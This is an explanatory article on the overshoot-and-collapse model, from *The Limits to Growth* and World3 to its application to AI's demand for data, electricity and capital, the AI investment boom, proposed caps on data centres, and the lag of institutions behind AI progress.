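# Overshoot and collapse as a model of rapid AI-driven change

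## What is overshoot and collapse, and what causes it?

Overshoot and collapse is a pattern in which a population, an industry or some other activity grows past the level its surroundings can support, then falls below the level it could once have kept up. It grows too large because the signals that ought to stop it arrive late, and it then damages whatever supported it. Ecologists apply the idea to animals that overgraze their range. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) brought it to a wide public. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote this study of the world economy for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and industrialists.

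Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to AI's demand for data, energy and capital, and one study of AI scaling uses the same modelling method as the 1972 book. Others apply it to the pace of AI relative to governments and societies. Many of them describe only a delay between fast-moving technology and the response to it. That is a weaker claim, because overshoot and collapse also requires a limit on the activity and damage to whatever sets that limit.

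### Stocks, loops and delays

The book is based on system dynamics, a method the MIT engineer Jay Forrester first used to simulate factories and supply chains. The method describes a system as a set of stocks and the chains of cause and effect that change them. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as a population, a forest or installed computing capacity.

In a reinforcing loop, growth produces more growth. For example, some of the goods that factories make are new machines, which then make more goods. In a balancing loop, a change sets off a response that counteracts it. For example, the more machines there are, the more of them wear out each year. Most real stocks are part of both kinds of loop, and they grow as long as the reinforcing loop is stronger. A delay is the time between a change and when the response to it takes effect. Meadows and colleagues note,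 for example, that about 15 years pass before a newborn child can have children, and that up to 20 years can pass between the release of some carcinogens and measurable harm to health.

Carrying capacity is the highest level of activity that can continue without damaging what supports it. If the balancing loops respond promptly, growth slows as activity nears that level and then stops. If they respond after a delay, activity grows past the carrying capacity, which is called overshoot. It then falls back and may swing above and below that level several times before it settles. These swings can be painful, but they leave the carrying capacity intact.

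Collapse also requires erosion, meaning that the overshoot must reduce the carrying capacity. Goats without predators strip a hillside, which can then feed fewer goats than before. Activity then has to collapse to well below the original carrying capacity.

A delay does little harm when change is slow. Meadows and colleagues compare the problem to driving. Drivers take a moment to react and cars take a moment to respond, so people learn not to drive too fast. A blindfolded driver who relies on a passenger's instructions has a much longer delay and can stay safe only by slowing down.

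### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the speed of growth matters. Activity starts at 10 and doubles every year, while the carrying capacity starts at 100. Someone measures activity once a year, and the brake takes effect two years after the first measurement above 100. Each year, the carrying capacity falls by 5 percent of the amount by which activity exceeds the remaining capacity. The table compares this case with one in which activity doubles every two years and everything else stays the same.

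| Year | Activity, doubling every year | Capacity left | Activity, doubling every two years | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 97 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 320 | 86 | 57 | 100 |
| 6 | 640 (brake acts) | 58 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | | | 113 | 99 |
| 8 | | | 160 | 96 |
| 9 | | | 226 (brake acts) | 90 |

In both cases, the brake acts two years after the first warning. With yearly doubling, the warning comes in year 4, and by year 6 activity has reached 640 and the carrying capacity has fallen to about 58. With the slower growth, the warning comes in year 7, and by year 9 activity has reached about 226 and the capacity has fallen only to about 90.

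If activity doubles every T years and the response takes D years, activity grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) between the warning and the response. That factor is 4 in the fast case and 2 in the slow one. The effect of a two-year delay therefore can't be judged without knowing the doubling time.

The figures also understate the damage in the fast case, because they stop when the brake acts. If activity then halves each year, perhaps because people need time to wind it down, the excess keeps doing damage as activity falls, and the capacity ends near 37 in the fast case and near 89 in the slow one. Speed is harmful here only because there is a limit on size. This differs from a rate-induced transition, in which the speed of an outside change, not its size, causes a shift to a different state.

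### World3 and its scenarios

World3, the computer model in *The Limits to Growth*, combines many such loops. Forrester sketched its predecessor in 1970 after a meeting of the Club of Rome, and Dennis Meadows led the team that built the full version. The model's five main variables are population, food production, industrial production, pollution and the remaining stock of nonrenewable resources. Births and investment drive the reinforcing loops, while the balancing loops include hunger, pollution and the rising cost of extracting the remaining resources. Each simulation runs from 1900 to 2100.

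The "standard run" assumes that the world continues to work as it did up to 1970. Industry grows until it needs an enormous flow of raw materials. As mines run down, extraction takes more capital and leaves less for new investment. Eventually investment no longer covers wear and tear, so the industrial base shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on fertiliser, machinery and fuel decline with it. Population keeps rising for a time because of its age structure, then falls as food and medical care run short.

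Meadows and colleagues doubled the initial stock of resources to test whether the collapse came from assuming too few. Industry then grew larger and released more pollution than the environment could absorb. Food production fell and the death rate jumped. A few more years of exponential growth also used up the extra resources. Similarly, in the invented example, raising the carrying capacity from 100 to 200 would delay the first warning by only one year.

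The team kept lifting limits. When they added recycling, pollution still ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran out. When they also doubled crop yields, industry grew until total pollution rose again despite the controls. Even when they added perfect voluntary birth control, growth ended before 2100 because of a combination of eroded land, scarce resources and pollution. Each remedy removed one balancing loop, but the reinforcing loops kept driving growth until another balancing loop stopped it.

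The stabilised run stops the reinforcing loops from driving growth by setting births equal to deaths from 1975 and limiting investment to replacing worn-out capital from 1990. Resource use and pollution per unit of output also fall to a quarter of their 1970 values, spending shifts from goods towards services and food, farmers restore their soil, and equipment lasts longer. Population then levels off slightly above its size in the early 1970s, with average income at about three times the world average of that time. Both the limits on growth and the other changes are necessary. If population and capital stop growing but technology stays as it was, the model avoids the steep collapse but still declines slowly as resources run short.

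*The Limits to Growth* presents these runs as scenarios, not forecasts. It deliberately omits the vertical scales from its graphs and states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". It also claims no validity for any curve after growth ends, because people in a collapsing society would change their behaviour in ways nobody could model. It does firmly conclude that, without major change in the system, growth in population and industry would certainly stop within a century. Understandably, many readers took this conditional forecast for an unconditional one.

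### Drawdown, and the reindeer of St Matthew Island

In the standard run, industry depends on ores and fuels that do not renew. No rate of use can continue forever on such a stock, so the carrying capacity it provides is temporary. This idea is central to *Overshoot* (1980) by the American sociologist William Catton, who called living off such stocks "drawdown". In his account, coal and oil allowed the Earth to support far more people than its yearly growth of plants could, but only while the fuel lasted, and people multiplied as if this extra capacity were permanent.

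In Catton's account, the delay has a different source than in the grazing example, where the animals pass a visible limit. Under drawdown, living standards can keep rising while the stock shrinks, so nothing looks wrong. A population can also end up in overshoot without growing, because the temporary part of its carrying capacity runs out.

The standard natural example of the whole pattern is a herd of reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 of them ashore as emergency food for 19 men at a radio station. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes what followed. The men left without shooting any, and the reindeer had an island full of lichen and no predators. The biologist David Klein estimated the herd at 1,350 in 1957 and counted 6,000 in the summer of 1963. In 1966 he found skeletons and 42 live reindeer.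 The only male was probably infertile, and the herd later died out.

In *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968), Klein reported that the island's females weighed 24 to 53 percent more than females in domestic herds in 1957. By 1963 that difference had disappeared, and so had most of the lichen. He concluded that the food supply, interacting with the climate, had controlled the size of the herd. Later writers often left out the climate.

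Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), think this reading is wrong. Klein had reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which looks like a herd running short of food. Miller, Barry and Calvert traced the 75 to an unrepresentative sample and put the figure at about 60 in both years. They argue that hunger from overgrazing would have taken years to reduce the herd, which was still growing by 28 percent a year when it crashed and lost 99 percent of its members in one winter. Crowding is not necessary for a crash, since 83 percent of the caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic died in the winter of 1996–97, when there were only about 0.03 animals per square kilometre. They think the snow of 1963–64 kept the reindeer from reaching their food and would have killed them however much lichen there was.

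Klein later went back to the weather records with two climatologists. They found that the winter had been one of the most extreme on record in the northern Bering Sea, and they concluded that it struck a herd whose food was already depleted. Miller and colleagues also accept that the reindeer had reduced the lichen to a remnant, and they expect that a decline would have come in time, but they deny that it had already begun.

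There is good evidence that the herd eroded its own carrying capacity. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, compared St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. St Matthew had 6 percent as much lichen as similar ground on Hall Island in 1985 and 12 percent in 2005, although a warmer and drier climate slowed the regrowth. It is much less certain that the erosion caused the collapse. The winter probably contributed more to the near-total loss in one season than the textbook version suggests.

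### The quarrel over data and technical progress

World3 has no island example to support it, and its critics first attacked its evidence. In the title of a 1973 critique, the economist William Nordhaus accused the modellers of measuring without data. He was criticising *World Dynamics*, Forrester's earlier book, though Bardi (2011), in *The Limits to Growth Revisited*, reads the critique as covering the MIT team's work too. In a passage reproduced in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), Nordhaus complained that Forrester had predicted a peak in living standards in 1990 "without the scantest reference to economic theory or empirical data". Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) published a response, *The debate on World dynamics*.

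The complaint partly applies to World3 as well. For instance, its curve for the effect of pollution on life expectancy assumes that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would do almost nothing and a hundred times would do great harm. The modellers had very little global data on this and called the curve a best guess. They argued that they had tried several curves and found the same general behaviour each time, because the structure of the feedback loops mattered more than the numbers in them. They added that governments were already making long-term decisions with the same incomplete information and no written model.

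A longer rebuttal came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, whose 1973 book was published abroad as *Models of Doom*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* rates it the most carefully argued reply. The Sussex group accepted that physical limits exist. They objected to the data, but mainly to how the model treated technology. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025), a history with little sympathy for the Sussex side, quotes the group's leading economist, Christopher Freeman, as writing that the MIT team underestimated "the possibilities of continuous technical progress". The Sussex researchers found that adding steady progress to every part of the model postponed the catastrophes indefinitely.

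The MIT team replied that this result was no surprise, since any model that assumes exponentially improving technology will produce exponential growth. Their own model had included medicine, birth control, better farming and the discovery of new resources from the start, and a user could turn on recycling and pollution control at any date. But they refused to assume that such improvements arrive by themselves, on time and at no cost. MacNeil reports that they described technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed". They answered the charge of poor data by accusing the Sussex group of attacking "the straw man of perfection".

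Beneath the rhetoric, the dispute is about how fast carrying capacity can grow compared with activity. In the invented example, if carrying capacity also doubled every year, it would stay ten times as high as activity and there would be no overshoot. Economists had a reason to expect growth of this kind. Scarcity raises prices, and high prices reward people who find substitutes, which creates a balancing loop that acts before the stock is gone. The Sussex group were right if that loop is quick enough, and the MIT team were right if it is slow or if the damage has no price, as with much pollution. World3 could not settle the question because each group put its own answer into the model as an assumption.

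### Fifty years of data

Some of the book's specific numbers were wrong. It projected around seven billion people in 30 years, based on the trends of the time. MacNeil puts the population in 2002 at about 6.27 billion and dates the seventh billion to 2010. But the book presented the model as a guide to general behaviour, and later researchers have mostly asked which scenario the world resembles.

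Graham Turner compared the original runs with 30 years of data in 2008 and with 40 years in 2012, and both times the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data with four scenarios from a later version of the model: the standard run, the run with doubled resources, one with very rapid technical progress, and the stabilised world. The closest matches were the doubled-resources run, which collapses through pollution, and the rapid-progress run, in which the worst declines do not come until late in the century.

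Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model itself. They took eight data series, most of them covering 50 years, and measured how far the model strayed from each. A program then varied 35 of the model's parameters one at a time, kept the set of values closest to the data, and started again from there. This reduced the total error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. The refitted model starts with 30 percent more resources than the standard run but still overshoots and collapses because those resources run out. Industrial output peaks at about the present day, and pollution peaks roughly 50 years later than in the standard run. Other weightings and starting values produced a similar pattern.

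This is weaker support than it first appears. The overall fit improved, but it got worse for food, for resources and for human welfare, where the error doubled. Carbon dioxide had to stand in for all pollution, and fossil fuel use for all nonrenewable resources, so the data are poorest for the two variables that could cause the collapse. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force comes out at 102 percent. Such values suggest that the program may have improved the fit without making the model more accurate.

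A more basic difficulty is that almost all the data come from the years of growth, when the scenarios look much alike. Nebel and colleagues found that the total errors of the standard and doubled-resources runs differ by less than 5 percent, although the two runs collapse for different reasons. A good match so far supports the model's account of growth but is little evidence for its account of the decline. Nebel and colleagues do point to falls in the human development and education indices from about 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic struck at the same time, and World3 cannot represent a shock of that kind.

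Dennis Meadows has never put much value on these exercises. In an interview, *Dennis Meadows on the 50th anniversary* (Heinberg, 2022), he compared them to checking through a microscope what somebody had seen through a telescope, and said that his team judged models by their usefulness, not their accuracy. He still thought that the world was following the standard run, and said the model's most serious omission was that it didn't account for energy separately. Judging World3 by its usefulness makes it hard to refute. Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but they also warn against relying on the timing of the peak. If the world economy is still growing in 2031, that will be evidence against their parameters, but much weaker evidence against the pattern of overshoot and collapse.

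## Could AI's demand for data, energy and capital overshoot its limits?

*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) applies the tools of the 1972 book to AI. The three University of Toronto researchers asked what keeps the industry building larger models and what might stop it. They argue that the full overshoot-and-collapse pattern, including erosion, could apply to AI in at least two ways, through training data and through ecosystems. Events since the paper's publication in January 2025 have already tested some of their expectations.

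### Six barriers and one brake

Bhardwaj and colleagues list six barriers to further growth, but they think only three of them currently hold the industry back.

| Barrier | Evidence they cite | Holding growth back in January 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to 75 percent | Yes |
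| Shortage of new data | Language datasets grew by about 66 percent a year, and public human-written text is running out | Yes |
| Poor returns on investment | Some large companies' data-centre spending needs about $600 billion of revenue a year to break even, and was about $500 billion short | No |
| Shortage of electricity | US data-centre capacity grew by nearly 2,000 percent from 2019 to 2024 | Yes |
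| Accountability for environmental damage | Google's emissions rose by nearly 50 percent from 2019 to 2023 | No |
| Organised resistance | Residents campaign against data centres, and technology workers protest against their employers | No |

Their diagram has six reinforcing loops. Larger models perform better, which attracts investment that pays for still larger ones. Competitive pressure adds to that investment, and hype adds to it through two more loops. Capital also pays for scaling directly, and larger models and new data centres each create demand for the other. The only balancing loop comes from the scaling laws, which link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Under these laws, each further gain in performance requires more resources than the last.

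Bhardwaj and colleagues included social and environmental damage in their diagram but drew no arrow from it back to growth, because they saw no "genuine accountability mechanisms" that would justify one. A company that takes water from a town during a drought may not suffer from the shortage, unlike goats that go hungry after stripping a hillside.

The model is a causal diagram with no equations or simulation. It shows the direction of each influence but not its strength. The count of six loops against one is therefore weak evidence of which side will prevail, because a shortage of electricity alone could outweigh all six.

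A balancing loop has also begun to form. The Spectator Australia reports that political opposition to data centres is causing delays and cancellations that raise costs. The loop is probably still weak, since total capacity keeps growing quickly.

### Efficiency and new power plants

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the industry's answers to the three active limits only postpone them. They begin with efficiency, quoting a forecast that a training run in 2030 could be 24 times as power-efficient as the run for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. The 2030 run would also be about 5,000 times as large, so it would still need roughly 200 times the power, or more than 5 gigawatts compared with Llama's peak of about 27 megawatts.

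They describe this as a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes an activity cheaper and so encourages more of it. The arithmetic shows only that growth can outpace gains in efficiency. In a rebound, those gains must also cause some of the growth. They accept that the strength of this effect "needs to be established".

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a PhD-level science exam, where the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

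Total spending, by contrast, rose. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If all that money bought work of constant difficulty at Roodman's prices, the amount of work would be growing about 50-fold a year, but much of the money goes to training and harder problems.

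Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall in prices. Zhu's index of about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for the quality of the models, fell about 52 percent a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their use of tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, rose faster than the price of a token fell. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many buyers move on to newer models that do more work per task. Heavier use as prices fall is consistent with a rebound, but it would also occur if buyers wanted better answers and would have paid for them even without the fall in prices.

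The industry is also responding by adding new power supply. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite deals such as Microsoft's $10 billion agreement for 10.5 gigawatts of renewable energy by 2030, and continued reliance on gas and coal. They classify this as "shifting the burden" because the new supply relieves the shortage but makes the industry depend on ever more power and draws attention away from models that need less.

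That label assumes that using less is the real solution. It fits a gas plant better than a wind farm. A gas plant uses up a finite stock of fuel, like the coal in Catton's account, so the capacity it adds is temporary. A wind farm can be replaced when it wears out, which leaves the question the MIT and Sussex teams disputed, whether capacity can grow as fast as demand.

### Training data and model collapse

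Developers train models partly on synthetic data, which is generated by other models, to make up for the shortage of human-written text. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a fix that fails. It supplies more data for a while, but it also spreads misinformation, makes authentic material harder to identify and can lead to model collapse, in which successive generations of models get worse as they learn from AI output.

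Suppose a model learns the average and spread of 100 people's heights and generates 100 artificial ones, and each later model learns only from the 100 heights generated by the one before. A sample tends to miss the rarest values, so the variance, a measure of spread, shrinks by 1 percent per generation on average. After 100 generations, about 37 percent of it is left, and very tall and very short heights have almost vanished. If 10 of the 100 heights in every generation come from real people, the variance instead settles at about 95 percent of its true value.

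Experiments with real models show the same dependence on the mixture. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Quality fell with each generation, but only slightly when a tenth of the original data stayed in the training set. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but levelled off when the output was added to it. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so what they do is closer to adding data than replacing it.

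Bhardwaj and colleagues treat model collapse as proven, and as their first case of overshoot and collapse. The limit is the supply of good human data. A delay is also plausible, because AI text is hard to recognise once it is online. They cite research showing that an attacker can remove any invisible watermark from an image. As evidence that the supply of human data is eroding, they cite Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use words. It shut down in 2024 because "generative AI has polluted the data".

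The erosion is much weaker than in the ecological cases, though. Training a model on a book doesn't use up the book the way reindeer use up the lichen they eat, and archives from before the spread of chatbots remain usable indefinitely. AI text can degrade only the supply of new material, which matters for recent events and changes in language but much less for arithmetic or chemistry. Developers can also go back to an old model if a new one turns out worse. The experiments therefore show how quality can decline, but they don't show that the industry is heading for such a decline.

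Progress since January 2025 is strong evidence against the predicted limits on data and performance. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that limits to performance, data and energy "currently prevent AI from scaling further". But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten areas of human cognition on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025.

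The forecast was wrong because it was based on models improving only through larger training runs. Developers found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model use more computation on each answer. The supply of human text may still be finite, but it no longer limits progress as it seemed to in 2024. Some of the constraint now comes from electricity and capital.

### Electricity and ecosystems

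Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity as of August 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025), and the agency expected that share to more than double by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI. The global share also doesn't show how much power is drawn locally. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) notes that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, that some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, and that Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times the size of the 2010 centre.

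Power is already scarce in places. Fudan University cites an IEA estimate that about 20 percent of planned data centres may face delays unless power problems ease. It also reports that new capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by 11 percent in 2025, largely because of a lack of power. *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed* (Stan, 2026) reports that the governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in June 2026 that AI would soon outpace the available supply.

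An electricity shortage like this limits growth but does not produce overshoot, which requires a delay between passing a limit and being slowed by it. Grids take years to expand, but that delay holds growth back. Chips can't run without electricity, so the limit takes effect as soon as the supply runs out. Companies can still waste money on buildings they can't connect to the grid.

Carbon emissions come closer to the full pattern of overshoot and collapse. Warming follows years after the emissions, most of the harm falls on other people, and the damage can reduce what ecosystems and farms support. *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) estimated emissions, including those from manufacturing servers, under growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey. In the worst case, AI data centres could use up the entire global carbon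 budget for 2040. This estimate assumes the industry achieves its growth ambitions, which the shortage of power may prevent.

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) tried to quantify this second case in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*. They added data centres to the 2004 version of World3 as a third source of long-lived pollution, alongside industry and farming. They assigned AI a share of industrial output and converted it into pollution with one coefficient for carbon and another for electronic waste. Both coefficients decline over time as technology improves. They then compared the result with the standard run.

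Pollution peaked later than in the standard run and 4 percent higher. It was 22 percent above the standard run in 2060 and 45 percent above it in 2100. By 2100 pollution was falling in both runs, so the same excess was a larger percentage of the standard run's level. Humanity's ecological footprint ended the century about 11 percent above the standard run.

The direction of these results was certain in advance, because the researchers added a source of pollution and changed nothing else. They left out any savings AI might bring to other industries, as well as AI's use of minerals and land. Guliyeva and colleagues say every coefficient could be wrong by a factor of ten and present the work as a proof of concept. Because World3 collapses in the standard run even without AI, the exercise can suggest how AI might deepen a global overshoot, but not that AI would cause one.

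### The investment race

Central bankers now worry about capital, the barrier that Bhardwaj and colleagues thought least pressing. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) that the five largest cloud companies will spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their commitments are outgrowing their earnings and free cash flow, so some are borrowing. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged that risks to stability "appear moderate". In June, the annual report warned of a possible "protracted investment bust", though Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that the BIS did not call the boom a bubble.

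A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. A textbook version shows why such contests waste money. Suppose five firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In equilibrium each spends 16, so together they spend 80 to win 100. If all five halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and they would all be better off. But each firm could then gain by spending more, so spending would not stay at the lower level.

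In the BIS model, investment also produces something useful, so the efficient amount is well above zero. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that actual investment is about 1.5 times the efficient amount on conservative assumptions, and about three times if demand responds less to price. Nobody can observe the efficient amount directly, and the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about future demand.

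Larger booms end in more disruptive busts, according to the paper. AI hardware is specialised and has few buyers outside the industry. If revenue disappoints and indebted firms all sell their equipment at once, its price collapses, and the more the firms have borrowed, the larger the losses. Chip makers and cloud companies also own stakes in AI laboratories that buy from them, so one firm's failure can spread to the others. The boom can last only if AI raises productivity strongly.

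In this account, competition drives the overspending, and delay helps turn it into a bust. The five firms in the textbook contest overspend even though they have full information and face no delays. In practice, firms must commit money well before they learn what AI will earn, and the paper finds that the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. The annual report adds that shortages of power and chips may push firms to lock in future capacity through long contracts, which leaves them more exposed if demand falls short.

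It is harder to find anything that a bust would permanently erode. The annual report compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. All four earlier booms ended in recessions, but trains still run on some of the lines whose first shareholders were ruined. AI chips age much faster than railway track, so less of the equipment would keep its value, but buildings, grid connections, trained models and know-how would survive.

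A bust would mainly harm credit markets. Lichtenberg reports that AI accounts for nearly half of all investment-grade bond issuance, and the BIS warns that a bust could cut off lending to smaller firms outside AI. Such damage can last for years, but credit markets do recover, so the boom and bust would look more like swings around a carrying capacity than a collapse.

In one scenario in the annual report, unlike in the investment race, automation erodes what supports it. If automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI, it reduces the consumer spending that makes further automation worth paying for. In a BIS simulation, economic growth first rises and then falls below its historical trend. A collapse would require firms to notice their shrinking market too late, but the firms in the simulation look ahead and stop investing as it shrinks, so the outcome is a slowdown.

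### Proposals to cap AI's growth

Bhardwaj and colleagues want the industry to pursue "frugal AI" and to ask what level of performance is good enough. O'Neill and colleagues go further, proposing caps on the energy that data centres use, "compute budgets" that limit computing itself, and taxes that make users pay for environmental harm. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, and they argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth will serve growth to the detriment of people and the environment. They use "overshoot" to mean that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries. Their use of the idea is weaker because they mention ecological collapse as a possible outcome but don't model the delay or the erosion that would lead to it.

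They argue for caps because of the rebound effect. If efficiency savings lead to more use, efficiency alone can't guarantee a lower total, so a cap is needed to limit the total directly. The stabilised run of World3 limited investment directly for the same reason.

American campaigners and politicians have taken up the idea of limits. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The bill was unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). In November the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, a group that campaigns against economic growth, proposed a Limits to AI Act to go further than a moratorium. The Resilience article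 that introduced it describes uncontrollable AI as a looming risk and says that AI is already doing harm through its energy and water demand and its air and noise pollution.

Limiting data-centre construction would make AI more expensive for the groups that politicians want to protect, according to an analysis reported in EconoTimes' *Data Center Restrictions Could Raise AI Costs for Vulnerable Groups, Small Firms*. The analysis recommends that data centres pay their own grid costs and that local communities decide how the centres operate. A bipartisan Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly keep the cost of data centres' power off consumers' bills, as Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reports.

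Charging for damage adds the arrow missing from the diagram by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and it lets growth continue where the benefits exceed the cost. It works only if governments can measure the damage and set the price in time. A cap is safer when the damage is delayed or irreversible, but it has to limit whatever causes the damage. A cap on computing would restrict a data centre that runs on wind as much as one that runs on coal, and a cap in one country may push construction to another. For carbon, an economy-wide cap on emissions would address the harm more directly than a cap on AI.

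## Could AI advance faster than governments and societies can respond?

Even if AI development has enough data, power and money, its effects could arrive faster than institutions can deal with them. In overshoot terms, AI capability grows through a reinforcing loop, while legislatures, courts, schools and employers absorb its effects at a limited rate. When effects arrive faster than that, unsolved problems accumulate. Correction comes late because people have to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

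The limit here is on how fast a society can adapt, rather than on how large something can grow, as with carrying capacity. A society might absorb a great deal of AI over a century but struggle with a small part of it in a year. A growing backlog of problems also shows only that institutions are falling behind. It would lead to collapse only if it damaged the institutions themselves, so that they solved fewer problems as more piled up.

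*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the lag as a "capability-control gap", which is what AI systems can do minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if control is improving. Neither quantity has a unit, so the equation can't measure the gap. Despite its title, the paper doesn't predict that AI will eliminate humanity.

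### Who predicts a lag and who predicts collapse

Most people who make this argument predict only that governments and societies will lag behind AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Rules can go out of date in the meantime. For instance, some rules require extra safeguards for models based on how much computing was used to train them, but developers can now improve a model by using more computing when it answers.

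Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, identifies three stages at which governments can be slow to respond to robots and other AI with a physical body: seeing what the machines are changing, acting on it, and getting help to the people affected. Even the first stage is hard, because if robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while workers keep picking and packing, the number of jobs stays the same and employment statistics don't reflect the change. Liu mentions late tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, where economic upheaval coincided with weak institutions, but calls these cases "illustrative rather than predictive".

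In March 2026, the Club of Rome, for which the MIT team wrote *The Limits to Growth*, called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve new problems at least as well as people. The signers of its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* include Ugo Bardi, whose history of the 1972 book appears above. They point out that a new UN scientific panel will need several months to organise and a full year to produce its first results, by which time AI will have advanced several generations. They warn that AGI without proper oversight could threaten civilisation, but they don't use the overshoot model or explain how the delay would lead to disaster. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), its co-president Paul Shrivastava says that by the time a threat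 becomes undeniable, there is much less opportunity to act.

Others had already made much the same appeal. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatures, requested a similar special session 18 months earlier. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures called on governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity increased about sixfold between the two requests for a special session.

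Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, comes closest to predicting a collapse. In February 2026 he discussed an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and argued that courts, regulators and companies need aligning with human interests as much as the models do, and that they are far behind the technology. He thinks these slow institutions make a collapse harder to avoid, but the causes he describes are physical limits and debt. He repeats Dennis Meadows's point that new tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them, so an economy devoted to growth would use AI to consume energy and materials faster. He also suspects that governments are counting on AI to help them outgrow their debts and could collapse if it fails, though he calls this speculation.

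### The adaptive limit

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to say how fast is too fast. The argument has five steps:

1. An economy can adapt to new technology only up to a certain speed, the adaptive limit. Contracts, degrees and careers take years to change.
2. Going faster brings no extra benefit in general, because the bottleneck is how quickly firms and workers reorganise.
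3. Going faster brings extra costs, such as unemployment, fraud and even a risk of extinction.
4. AI is already going faster. Nardo's "rough intuition" is that the economy needs 5 to 10 years to absorb the original ChatGPT, but GPT-4 followed about three months later.
5. Developers should therefore slow down.

Nardo proposed limiting the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the actual rate at about fourfold a year, or eightfold every 18 months.

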